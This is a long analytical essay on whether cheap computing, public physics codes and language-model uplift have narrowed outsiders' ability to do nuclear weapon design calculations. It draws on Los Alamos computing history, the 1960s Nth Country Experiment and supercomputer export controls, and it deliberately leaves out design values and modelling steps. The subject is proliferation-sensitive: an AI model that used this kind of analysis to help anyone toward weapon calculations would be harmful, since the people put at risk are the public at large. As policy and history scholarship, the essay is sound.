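# Cheap computing, public physics codes and language models: has the nuclear design calculation gap closed?

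## What it takes to get an answer from a physics code

The calculation gap is the difference between what a nuclear weapons laboratory could compute about a design and what capable outsiders could. It was wide in the first decades of the nuclear age, when governments owned most of the fast computers and the laboratories wrote their own programs. Since then, computing has become cheap, and reactor engineers, astronomers and medical physicists have built large simulation programs that universities now teach to graduate students.

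The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that simulation and specialised nuclear engineering, which only advanced nuclear-armed states once had, are increasingly accessible, and that language models "may soon" substitute for the skilled people a weapons programme has needed. In their worst case, AI systems rival whole design teams within a few years. This forecast combines two claims that need different evidence: that outsiders have the tools, and that they have the skill to use them or can get it from a machine. Judging AI risk requires separating them, because a model that supplies skill matters a great deal if a shortage of skill held outsiders back, but much less if they could already compute what they needed or if something other than calculation was stopping them.

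The evidence here comes from history, policy documents, public risk assessments and tests on civil problems. It excludes design values, weapon modelling steps and anything else that would help someone do a weapon calculation.

### Physics codes, neutronics and hydrodynamics

A physics code is a computer program that solves equations describing a physical system. The user writes an input that specifies the shapes, materials, starting conditions and quantities to calculate, and the code returns numbers. Physics codes produce weather forecasts and predictions of the drag on an aircraft wing.

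Neutronics is the calculation of how neutrons move through and react with matter. Reactor operators use it to predict how power spreads through the fuel, and shielding engineers use it to decide how thick a concrete wall must be. Many neutronics codes use the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by following many randomly sampled particle histories. NEA's beginners' course, *Introduction to the Monte Carlo simulation of radiation transport* (2023), describes how such a code works. The code launches a particle from the source, then uses measured probabilities to draw a random distance to its next collision. It draws what happens at the collision and adds any contribution to a running total. It repeats these steps until the particle leaves the modelled region or its energy drops below a limit the user has set, then launches the next particle.

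Hydrodynamics is the calculation of how matter flows, including under shock. Astrophysicists use it to follow a supernova's blast wave through the surrounding gas, and safety engineers use it to estimate the pressure on a building after a gas explosion. It is also central to civil research on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses small fuel capsules, usually with lasers, to produce fusion. Most hydrodynamics codes divide space into cells and time into short steps. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many steps, so the work increases about sixteenfold, which is a large part of why flow problems have always used as much computing power as people could buy.

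### What a calculation needs besides a computer

A historical paper on wartime computing has a useful inventory. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, begins with the obvious things: machines, a building with power and cooling, networks, storage, and staff to run it all. Scientific computing needs more. Somebody has to identify the problem and the equations, somebody has to develop numerical methods for solving them and turn those into programs, and there have to be users "to determine the problems, set them up, and interpret the solutions". Sorted by where an outsider would get each item today, the inventory looks like this:

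| What the calculation needs | Where it comes from now |
|---|---|
| Machines, storage, power | Cheap or rented hardware, except for the largest problems |
| Numerical methods | Textbooks, journals and public software |
| Programs | Public software, for a wide range of civil problems |
| Choice of problem and equations | People |
| Setting up and debugging the input | People, with growing help from language models |
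| Interpreting the result | People, with help that is harder to assess |

The exception in the first row matters because how far cheap computing closes the gap depends on the problem. Archer notes that a phone can now solve the ballistics problems that occupied wartime computing centres, while Los Alamos still buys some of the largest supercomputers in the world for its hardest work.

The lower rows take more human work than an outsider might expect. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tests whether language models can write inputs for PHITS, a Monte Carlo code used for reactor shielding, proton therapy and radiation in space. It reports that a significant share of the effort in a radiation study goes into constructing, debugging, validating and maintaining the inputs, as opposed to running them. The PHITS input language is fairly relaxed about formatting but "unforgiving in physics". If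 the user leaves a gap in the outer boundary of the geometry, the run may stop with an error, which at least alerts the user to the mistake. If the user defines the energy ranges of the requested output wrongly, the run can finish normally and give meaningless numbers. The NEA course also lists user mistakes, including mistyped inputs, wrong units and wrong normalisation (scaling the result to the wrong source strength). It calls wrong normalisation "quite common".

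Hardware, software and skill can therefore reach outsiders at different times, so whether the calculation gap has closed is a separate question for each. Export officials in the 1980s and 1990s argued mostly about hardware. Public codes changed outsiders' access to software, and language models only began to offer a substitute for skill around 2025.

### Verification and validation

Once a code runs and produces a number, the standard way to decide whether to believe it has two parts, verification and validation. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. *Verification and Validation*, from the Dutch maritime institute MARIN, summarizes this as whether "we are solving the equations right". Validation means checking the code's predictions against measurements of the real system. A code can pass verification and still fail validation if its equations leave out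 something important.

Verification is mostly mathematics and computing. A developer runs the code on a problem with a known exact answer, or repeats a calculation on finer and finer grids and checks whether the result converges. Users of a public code don't have to redo much of this work, because the code can come with its test problems and they benefit from the errors that earlier users found.

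Validation is harder to transfer. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study requested by the US nuclear weapons agency, the Department of Energy's science office and an Air Force research office, starts from the observation that models "are not reality". It gives the example of an ocean model, which needs starting values for the temperature, salinity and velocity of the water over the whole planet, and nobody knows these precisely. The model also has to represent a continuous ocean on a grid and leave out some phenomena, because including everything would make it too complicated to run.

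Two of the council's principles apply directly to the calculation gap. First, validation concerns particular quantities. The same model may predict one quantity very well and another badly, so a claim that a code is validated is incomplete unless it names the quantity. Second, a comparison with measurements gives direct information only about the conditions those measurements cover. For other conditions, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the old evidence is relevant. For example, rerunning an ocean model that matches a century of surface temperatures will not show whether it is right about deep currents in a much warmer world.

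An outsider who downloads a well-tested reactor code gets a tool with a record of success on reactors, but must still judge how far that record applies to some other system.

### Precision and accuracy

The Monte Carlo method gives a clean illustration of what more computing can and cannot buy. Imagine a thin sheet of material that lets exactly half of the particles through. The code fires $N$ particles at it and reports the fraction that pass. If the true chance of passing is $p$, the typical relative error from random sampling is

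$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

and with $p = 1/2$ this is simply $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ten thousand histories give an error of about 1%, and a million give about 0.1%. A lecture from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2016) treats this as the main criticism of the method: each extra digit costs 100 times as many samples. A machine a thousand times faster cuts the random error only about 32-fold in the same running time.

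Real problems are often harder than the sheet. If only one particle in 10,000 gets through, as might happen behind a thick shield, a million histories give about a hundred successes and a statistical error near 10%. OpenMC's *Introduction*, part of the documentation for that public code, correctly states that this kind of error becomes arbitrarily small with enough particles. Cheap hardware is very good at running the extra particles.

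Suppose the user has typed in the wrong density, so that the simulated sheet lets 55% through instead of the true 50%. Ten thousand histories return about 55%, give or take half a percentage point. A million return 55%, give or take a twentieth of a point. The extra computing makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy, and repeating the run with different random numbers gives nearly the same result. More computing power improves precision, which is how closely repeated runs agree with one another, but not accuracy, which is how close they come to the truth.

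Errors in data behave the same way, and they can grow. The NEA course gives the example of a shielding wall ten attenuation lengths thick, where an attenuation length is the distance over which the radiation falls by a factor of about 2.7. A 10% error in the absorption data is equivalent to misjudging the wall's thickness by one attenuation length, and the course puts the resulting error in the wall's effectiveness at a factor of 2.8. Running more histories can't fix this error, or one in the water content of the concrete, which matters and which engineers often don't know well.

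A user can also calculate the wrong quantity. Someone who wants to know whether a room is safe might use the code to calculate the number of neutrons entering it. The result may be correct to four digits, but it doesn't give the dose a person in the room would receive, because dose also depends on the neutrons' energies. The code shows no error message because the calculation ran correctly.

### Tacit knowledge and uplift

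Experienced users catch many such problems by noticing that a result looks odd. Part of their knowledge is tacit, meaning skill and judgement learned from practice and colleagues that documents do not fully convey. Even a beginners' course relies on such judgement a little. The NEA slides advise plotting results in two or three dimensions because people are good at judging by eye whether a simulation has run long enough.

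Weapons designers have made a stronger version of the claim. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists at a US weapons laboratory attempted a design from open sources. In newly declassified papers on the experiment, National Security Archive (2025) found a veteran designer arguing that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding is much harder to transfer. The Archive connects this to a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who described design judgement as communal, with individuals making proposals and senior colleagues reviewing them. If that is right, a lone physicist with an excellent computer would lack the part of the skill that belongs to a group.

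It is less clear how much of the skill in running a physics code is tacit in this strong sense. Some of it is merely unwritten. Ji and Boriskina recovered undocumented rules of PHITS by having a language model read the source code and an expert correct the result, which suggests that at least some craft knowledge can be written down with some effort.

The AI safety literature measures a model's contribution as uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline for this comparison at open documents, search engines and commodity software. By that standard, a public physics code and its manual are part of the baseline, so a model that only repeats the manual adds little, while one that turns a vague question into a sound input could add a lot. *Principles and Guidelines for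 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, use "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for help to people who are already skilled. Both kinds of help matter for the calculation gap, because the capable outsider in the definition may well have a doctorate in physics.

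Two biology trials from February 2026 show that how much language models help novices can depend on the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a physical laboratory. Access to models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, although it did help with cell culture, and participants with and without access rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on a computer, and access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with a much larger gain on one coding task. The second trial seems closer to running a physics code, which is also computer work. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could score the trial's answers, while a person running a new calculation has no answer key and must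 decide whether to believe the output.

### The place of fissile material

None of this would produce a weapon, which also needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most analysts regard obtaining this material as the main barrier. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) finds that acquiring enough highly enriched uranium is the most difficult step in making an improvised device, and that non-state actors could not build and run the plants needed to produce such material. The National Security Archive also calls access to fissile material "the most significant barrier" to proliferation, but accepts that design information deserves protection too.

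Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% of the project's money went to plants for producing fissile material and 4% to Los Alamos, the design laboratory. In dollars of the time, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists about $1.19 billion for the uranium site at Oak Ridge, $390 million for the plutonium site at Hanford and $74 million for Los Alamos. Calculation accounted for only part of the Los Alamos figure. Cost is a crude measure of difficulty, though, because a few very able people can cost little and still be hard to find.

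For a state, which can build such plants, part of the obstacle is that others can see them. Allison and Herzog, who worry about AI more than most, attribute the past success of monitoring to the difficulty of acquiring the material and the visibility of large nuclear infrastructure, though they think that balance may be shifting. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own body, is less worried. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), its report, identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge", as the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor. That conclusion is convenient for companies whose products provide knowledge, and the Forum's workshops excluded weapons development because assessing it would have required classified information. But the National Academies, which don't share the companies' interest, reached a similar conclusion,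 and it means that closing the calculation gap completely would still leave the hardest part of the work undone.

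## From human computers to the Nth Country Experiment, 1943 to 1967

In 1943 a "computer" was usually a person. Organised groups had done scientific calculations since the eighteenth century, mostly for astronomical and navigation tables, and by the twentieth century most members were women. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, describes how Los Alamos, the wartime US bomb laboratory in New Mexico, set up such a group soon after it opened. Its Theoretical Division had very little time to solve equations that nobody could solve by algebra. Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, two young physicists who had run a hand-computing group at Berkeley, ordered electromechanical desk calculators and looked for people to operate them.

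They found about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to the laboratory's scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, encouraged hiring spouses because they already lived on the site and needed no extra housing or security investigation. Several of the volunteers had degrees in mathematics or science. Kay Manley, who had studied mathematics and English, said the laboratory's nursery school made it possible for her to work. Jean Bacher and Mici Teller shared childcare, one computing in the mornings and the other in the afternoons. Members of the Women's Army Corps joined at the end of the first summer, at lower pay, and eventually made up about half the group. With 25 people, the group was the largest in the division.

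Mary Frankel, who was married to Stanley and had degrees in psychology and mathematics, was the first supervisor. She turned each physics problem into written instructions, in effect a program, that someone could follow without knowing the physics. In Archer's example, a sheet for averaging two numbers had one row for locating the first number, one for locating the second, one for adding them and one for dividing by two. Every operation in a long calculation needed that much detail. Five or six people worked on pieces of the same problem at once, and most problems took between part of a day and a few days. The group did the whole calculation twice for the more important problems, with a supervisor checking it at intermediate points.

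Dust from passing trucks wore out the calculators. Sending them to Santa Fe or Albuquerque for repair delayed the work, so the physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis began repairing them in their shared office. Donald Flanders, a mathematician who took over the group in late summer, had everyone use the fastest model and designed forms that sped up the calculations. By the end of 1943 the group still couldn't produce some of the answers in time, and the laboratory couldn't hire more people because it had no housing for them.

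### Punched cards and their operators

The laboratory's procurement officer, Dana Mitchell, had come from Columbia University, where the astronomer Wallace Eckert used IBM accounting machines to calculate the motions of the moon. Businesses used these machines for payrolls and sales records. Each machine performed one simple operation, such as adding, multiplying or sorting, on numbers punched as holes into cards. Los Alamos ordered a set, which arrived on 4 April 1944. Secrecy prevented IBM from sending an installation crew, so Feynman, Frankel and Nelson assembled the machines from wiring diagrams. John Johnston, an IBM technician whom the Army had drafted and assigned to Los Alamos, arrived a few days later and made the final adjustments.

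Programming these machines meant rewiring their plug boards. Operators carried decks of cards from one machine to the next, and each full circuit of the room advanced the calculation by one small time step. In March, before the machines came, Feynman and his colleagues had tested the procedure with the human computers. One person only added, another only multiplied, and they passed their results along on index cards. The group matched the speed that the physicists expected from the machines. Once the machines were running, Feynman staged a race between them and the human computers. The two sides stayed nearly tied for two days, until the people began to tire.

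The punched-card machines also took a lot of skilled work to run. Naomi Livesay was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on them. She had completed the coursework for a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Wisconsin, but, according to Lewis, the department gave her a lesser degree because her professors thought women had no place in the subject. She designed the plug-board programs and trained and supervised about 20 operators, none of whom had used punched-card machines before. They worked in three shifts, six days a week. When a step was too complicated for the machines, the operators sent it to the people at the desk calculators. Dust made the relays stick, which caused errors. Nobody had time to repeat whole problems, so the operators corrected mistakes in the leading digits and ignored the rest.

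The first problem took three months. The group was still finishing fewer than one problem a month in early 1945, and it finished none in March. Feynman thought part of the trouble was that the Army operators didn't know what the work was for, and he got permission to tell them. They completed 12 problems in the next four months. Archer thinks the talk probably took place in April, but attributes much of the gain to the operators' own idea of using cards of different colours. This let them run up to three problems at once by using machines that had been standing idle. New hardware doesn't explain the jump, because the better multiplying machines that IBM built specially for Los Alamos had been in use since November 1944. Practice and the approaching deadline may explain some of it.

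The hand-computing group went on working until the mid-1950s. Lewis argues that it has nearly vanished from the history because enthusiasts for electronic machines wrote the early accounts. Lewis also cites historians of the wartime laboratory who attribute much of its speed to the theorists' ability to simplify a problem without losing what mattered in it, which no calculator or punched-card machine could do.

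### Electronic computers in the atomic laboratories

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was a far bigger jump in speed. It took 30 seconds to do a calculation that took a human computer 20 hours, so it was about 2,400 times faster. The Army had wanted it for artillery tables, but its builders finished it too late for the war. Seidel (1996) recounts in *From Mars to Minerva* that its first job was instead a calculation for Los Alamos about a proposed thermonuclear weapon. The job began in December 1945 and used a million punched cards.

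Weapons work and new computers were then routinely linked. The mathematician John von Neumann, a Los Alamos consultant whom Livesay and her assistant Eleanor Ewing had taught to rewire plug boards, designed a computer at Princeton. Metropolis and IBM both used it as the basis for their own machines, Metropolis for MANIAC at Los Alamos and IBM for the 701, its first fully electronic computer. Los Alamos received the first 701 installed outside IBM, and by 1956 it had retired its last punched-card calculators. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with computing central to its work. In Britain, William Penney obtained time for the weapons programme on a Ferranti computer at the University of Manchester in 1951, and acquired the next model for the programme in 1954.

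Some of this expertise left the laboratories almost at once. Frankel and Nelson started one of California's first computer consultancies in 1947. Richard Hamming, who had helped to program the punched-card machines, went to Bell Labs and devised the error-correcting Hamming codes. John Kemeny, one of the Army operators, later helped to invent the BASIC programming language. IBM came out of the war convinced that it was worth selling to scientists. Seidel describes the following decades as a partnership in which the atomic laboratories, industry and universities applied computers to many kinds of physics. The laboratories, which had the widest lead in computing, thus helped to build the industry that later reduced that lead.

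In the early 1960s that lead was still large. A weapons laboratory had some of the fastest computers in the world, codes written for its own problems, and staff who had spent years learning when to trust the results. Livermore then ran an experiment to see how far a few outsiders could get with only some of these advantages.

### Three physicists and a set of rules

France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and US analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nobody knew how much protection secrecy gave. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes Groves's 1945 testimony that the big secret was "that the thing went off", which everybody knew by then.

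The Nth Country Experiment began at Livermore in May 1964. Its purpose, set out in a memorandum reprinted in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), was to find out whether "a few well trained people without contact with classified information" could produce a credible weapon design with modest effort. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, edited the report and coordinated the technical correspondence with the participants.

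All three participants had received their doctorates in 1964. David Dobson had worked on beta decay at Berkeley, and David Pipkorn on solid-state physics at Illinois. Both held one-year postdoctoral posts at Livermore and agreed to give half their time to the experiment. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium at Wisconsin, joined full-time in March 1965. He was an Army officer on assignment, and the *Guardian* later reported that the experiment was an Army project, but Burr points out that a civilian agency ran the laboratory. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the three as typical of the physicists Livermore hired, with no training in hydrodynamics or the theory of how neutrons spread, and little knowledge of reactors.

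The rules tried to isolate design from the rest of a weapons programme. Livermore left out the politics and the production of nuclear material. It also removed engineering and procurement by telling the participants to assume they could get any material made in any shape. They could use any unclassified publication. They needed security clearances to read their own notebooks, because US law treats weapon design information as secret whoever produces it.

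Livermore required the participants to put every technical question to a supervising committee in writing, so that they would not pick up hints. Frank worried about "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Laboratory staff could answer only what the participants had asked. Dobson and colleagues compare this to a tourist who asks a New Englander whether a road goes to Boston and is told "yes", but not that he is driving the wrong way.

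The same rule applied to computing. The participants could use Livermore's computers, but they had to submit each calculation to the committee, stating the problem, its boundary conditions and the result they wanted. Laboratory staff ran the calculation and returned the results, but didn't hand over the codes. From the inventory of what a calculation needs, Livermore supplied the machines, at least some of the programs and experienced people to run them, while the participants chose the problem and interpreted the answer.

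### How long it took

Livermore had planned for one year. The chronology in Frank's report shows how the work stretched:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 1964 | Dobson and Pipkorn start, half-time |
| March 1965 | Selden joins, full-time |
| December 1965 | First complete design on paper |
| April 1966 | First version of the final design |
| September 1966 | The participants submit the April version as final |
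| December 1966 | Complete draft of the report |
| April 1967 | Hypothetical test |

For the "test", Livermore told the participants to assume that somebody had built and fired their device, and gave them results to interpret. The committee held a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

The total effort was about three person-years, including documentation. The participants estimated that writing the main report took about half a person-year, although they thought the writing had also clarified their ideas. The 1969 account counts the other documentation too, and puts the share at almost half of all the effort. A real weapons programme could have skipped much of this work, which was needed to leave a record of the experiment.

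Late in 1965 the participants decided they needed further calculations before they could submit a design. They expected to finish these and hand in a final design in "a month or two". The first version took until the following April, and the report took until December. They later wrote that if they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted a design based on what they understood in 1965. They kept underestimating the time they needed throughout 1966, and Selden later called it "incredible" how often they had done so.

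### Was calculation the obstacle?

This episode is the best evidence for the idea that calculation held the novices back. They had a design on paper and chose to spend most of another year on what they had begun as a short round of calculations. The work seems to have been worthwhile, since they wrote that it unexpectedly brought them to a completely new level of understanding. They would presumably have finished sooner if the calculations had been quicker to specify, run and check.

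It doesn't follow that they were short of computing power. The participants don't complain about slow computers in the released text, though it is heavily redacted and such a complaint may exist. They do complain about communication. At first they were embarrassed by how little they knew, and because senior members of the laboratory were answering their requests, they put off some and never made others. Later they spent a lot of time wording requests so that the replies would be useful, and each side had to guess what the other meant. They once skipped a request to save time, then spent considerably longer making sure their own estimates were adequate.

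Even with perfect communication, they would have had to work out what to ask. Dobson and colleagues record that "a major part of the problem was to come up with the right questions". A faster computer would not have helped much with this, and the rules kept away experienced colleagues who might have helped. In the 1967 report, Frank acknowledged that the three physicists lacked the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their work to a larger group of equally talented people with different backgrounds.

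Some of the delay had more ordinary causes. Two of the three worked part-time, and in the first period they tended to work separately and duplicated each other's efforts. By their own account, they worked hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks. They also chose the harder of the two approaches the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a government in a hurry might not share a scientist's preference for an interesting problem.

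Livermore ran the experiment once, with one team, so it can't show how these causes compare. No second group did the same work without computers, or with computers and free conversation. The participants' account suggests that calculation took a lot of time, mostly because they had to learn what to calculate and when to trust the answer. An outsider in the 1960s would have had the same trouble, as well as a shortage of computers, which these three didn't face.

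They were also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. According to the National Security Archive, Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of US physicists with doctorates. It is hard to say what a less able team would have done in the same time. A real programme might equally have found better people, or more of them, and let them talk to each other.

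Frank was also the designer who made the remark about stolen blueprints that the National Security Archive connects with tacit knowledge. He told his audiences that people after the war seemed to believe in a secret that would fit on "a few pieces of paper", but that most technical people would think understanding mattered at least as much to the success of a design programme. The experiment he was introducing supports him only in part. Nobody taught Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden to understand weapons, but they learned a good deal from published physics. They acknowledged that they had advantages over the wartime scientists, because they knew that a bomb was possible and had 20 more years of open literature to read.

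### What the result shows

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment began without the specialist knowledge that designing a bomb seemed to require. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), an article based on interviews with them, summarises the result as showing that three postdoctoral researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working bomb. "No weapons knowledge" would be more accurate, since Dobson had written a thesis on the beta decay of a nucleus.

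Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, searched the redacted Summary Report for a sign that anyone except the participants expected the design to work, and found none. In the surviving part of their critique, Eby and Germain wrote that detailed calculations with the laboratory's own codes, which the participants did not have, disagreed with some of the participants' figures. They considered the participants' confidence in their predicted result unwarranted. The only favourable verdict Wellerstein could find was Dobson's recollection, decades later, of Frank saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Wellerstein thought that comparison too vague to mean much. He concluded that there was no proof of a flop but "no evidence that it was a success", and that citing the experiment to show that design is easy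 was unwarranted and perhaps misleading.

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published the 1969 report, in which Frank tells his audience that the experiment succeeded and that its success was unclassified. The Archive also published a State Department notice for one of the briefings, which says that three physicists working part-time had achieved a "workable" design. The notice is weak evidence, because its author had learned about the experiment from an earlier briefing in the same series. Frank's statement is stronger evidence, because he was a professional designer who had seen the laboratory's calculations, and he was speaking to officials cleared to ask for details. Wellerstein's 2012 doubt about whether Livermore judged the design workable therefore no longer holds.

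That verdict is compatible with the disagreement over the figures, because a design can be workable even if its designers are wrong about how well it would perform. The goal was only a credible design with a "militarily significant" effect. The committee never defined that phrase for the participants beyond saying that a few such weapons should matter to a small country's foreign relations.

The new documents don't undermine Wellerstein's more general argument. In his view, the hardest part of design since the 1940s has been having good reason to believe that the device will work as intended, and the established powers got that confidence from nuclear tests. The participants thought their design credible without a test, but they learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that the laboratory agreed. Its reviewers had better codes and long experience of comparing codes with explosions.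 A real Nth country would have had no such reviewers, and would have had to decide whether to spend a great deal of money based only on its own judgment of its design and calculations.

An appendix to the 1967 report names plutonium production as the major expense, with several hundred people on the payroll, compared with three for the design. Nobody at Livermore built any part of the device, and the rules allowed any material to take any shape, so the experiment left out the work of machinists, chemists and explosives engineers. Wellerstein also warns against applying the result to terrorists, because the participants made their choices on behalf of a state that wanted a small arsenal. But Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, told Stober after the attacks of September 2001 that he thought a terrorist group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

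## The dispute over supercomputer exports, from the 1980s to 2006

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment could send their calculations to a weapons laboratory's computers. A real Nth country would have had to build or buy its own, and the first commercial supercomputers came from a US company, Cray Research, in the mid-1970s. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how the US government quickly saw the machines' military potential and began to restrict their sale. Sales were easy to restrict at first. The early machines were hard to acquire and use secretly because they were large, Cray made few of them, and buyers needed the company's help for a long time.

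The United States and its allies already limited their trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949. After Japanese companies learned to make supercomputers in the early 1980s, Washington and Tokyo agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to countries outside the bloc as well. As the Cold War ended, officials worried less about the Soviet Union and more about new nuclear states. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could build an arsenal without exploding a device, so the absence of observed tests would not be reassuring.

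### The case for refusing sales

In 1990 IBM and Cray wanted to sell supercomputers to universities and companies in Brazil, Israel and India. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, attacked the plan in The Washington Post (1990). He conceded that a country could build a first bomb without a supercomputer, but warned that a fast computer would then let designers refine warheads and missiles with few physical tests. This would matter most to countries short of money and experts. He cited an Energy Department estimate that scientists with 1940s calculators would need five years to do what a Cray did in one second.

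The companies offered security plans that would let US inspectors visit and see who had used the computer and for what. Milhollin doubted that this could work. One buyer was the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, and airflow calculations for an aircraft are basically the same as those for a missile. An inspector could therefore read every log and still not know what the work was for. Milhollin also believed that all three countries had broken or evaded promises about inspections of nuclear imports.

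IBM and Cray also wanted the government to raise the speed above which a computer legally counted as a supercomputer, since ordinary machines were catching up. Milhollin replied that by the same logic the United States should sell its old Atlas missiles, because it now had better ones. He was right about the danger, since an older computer can still do the same calculations after a faster model comes out. The analogy is weaker on supply, because a government can't withhold a computer that thousands of businesses are buying as easily as it can withhold an old missile.

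Both sides drew lessons from Cray's attempt to sell a machine to India. The sale collapsed in 1993 after a long licence review. By then, India had developed its own supercomputer and put it on the market. The US Chamber of Commerce's Willard Workman called the case "a horror story". Supporters of controls told Johnston that the delay had set back India's covert weapons work, and that India would hardly have built its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. Neither side seems to have had direct evidence of what Indian weapons designers would have done with the Cray.

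### MTOPS, tiers and inspections

In the 1990s, officials controlled computer exports by speed, which they rated in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This rating measures a machine's theoretical capacity, which can differ considerably from how fast it runs a particular program. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the licence threshold from 1992, when the Commerce Department set it at 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration announced an increase to 2,000 in 1993, but settled on 1,500 in early 1994 after Japan refused to go higher and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lobbied for a lower figure.

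In January 1996 the administration raised the limits again and sorted countries into four tiers based on factors including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States.

| Tier | Examples | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
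| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales essentially banned |

The tier 3 rule made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian. A company selling a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese institute needed no licence if it judged the institute to be civilian. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sent 77 such machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

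The U.S. government could still inspect a computer after delivery. GAO found that these visits established where the machine was but not how it was being used. Energy Department laboratory officials said that users could easily hide the purpose of their work and that the inspectors had no training in computers. Determining the use would have required experts to examine the machine's internal data, which was expensive and which few hosts would have welcomed. China allowed no visits until it reached an agreement with the United States in June 1998.

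Buyers could also upgrade a machine after delivery. Johnston reports that Chinese customers had bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit, and added processor boards to take them well over it. But when GAO asked government agencies about violations, they gave no evidence that countries of concern had done this with US machines. The agencies had little idea what happened to a computer after delivery, so their lack of evidence is only weak evidence that no such upgrades took place.

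### Doubts about controlling hardware

Some computer specialists thought the policy relied on a confused idea of what a supercomputer was. In 1990 Jack Worlton published a report called *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. Johnston quotes Worlton's complaint in the report that "supercomputer" had come to mean everything and therefore nothing, which was a problem for officials who had to use the word in a regulation. Worlton had been questioning popular beliefs in the field for years, including in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (Worlton, 1981), at a conference sponsored by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories.

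The most influential doubts came from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned. It argued that the controls made sense only if three premises held: there were important national security problems that nobody could solve properly without a fast computer, some countries of concern had the scientists and the military means to pursue those problems, and the computers had features that made control possible.

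Goodman and colleagues turned the premises into a range of speeds. The bottom was the speed of machines so common, small and easy to resell that no realistic effort could keep track of them. The top was the speed needed for the first important military applications above that level. A government could usefully set its export threshold anywhere in between, but if the bottom rose past the top, no threshold would work. They put the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One of the applications they listed, military weather forecasting, needed around 10,000 MTOPS, so by their projection machines fast enough for it would be too widespread to control within about four years.

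They still thought the controls viable in the short term, but they suspected that most national security uses of fast computers were already possible, or would be by 2000, on machines that nobody could control. They wrote that the government "should not delude itself" that the policy was holding those uses back. They also advised it to look for advantages other than hardware, such as American users' long experience with these machines, which they called "a strategic asset, not easily duplicated abroad".

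### The sales to Russian weapons laboratories

In late 1996 the administration was considering a request from Hewlett-Packard to sell a supercomputer to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. It refused that request and a similar one from IBM. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had bought several American machines anyway, without an export licence. They came from Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray, and were for the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

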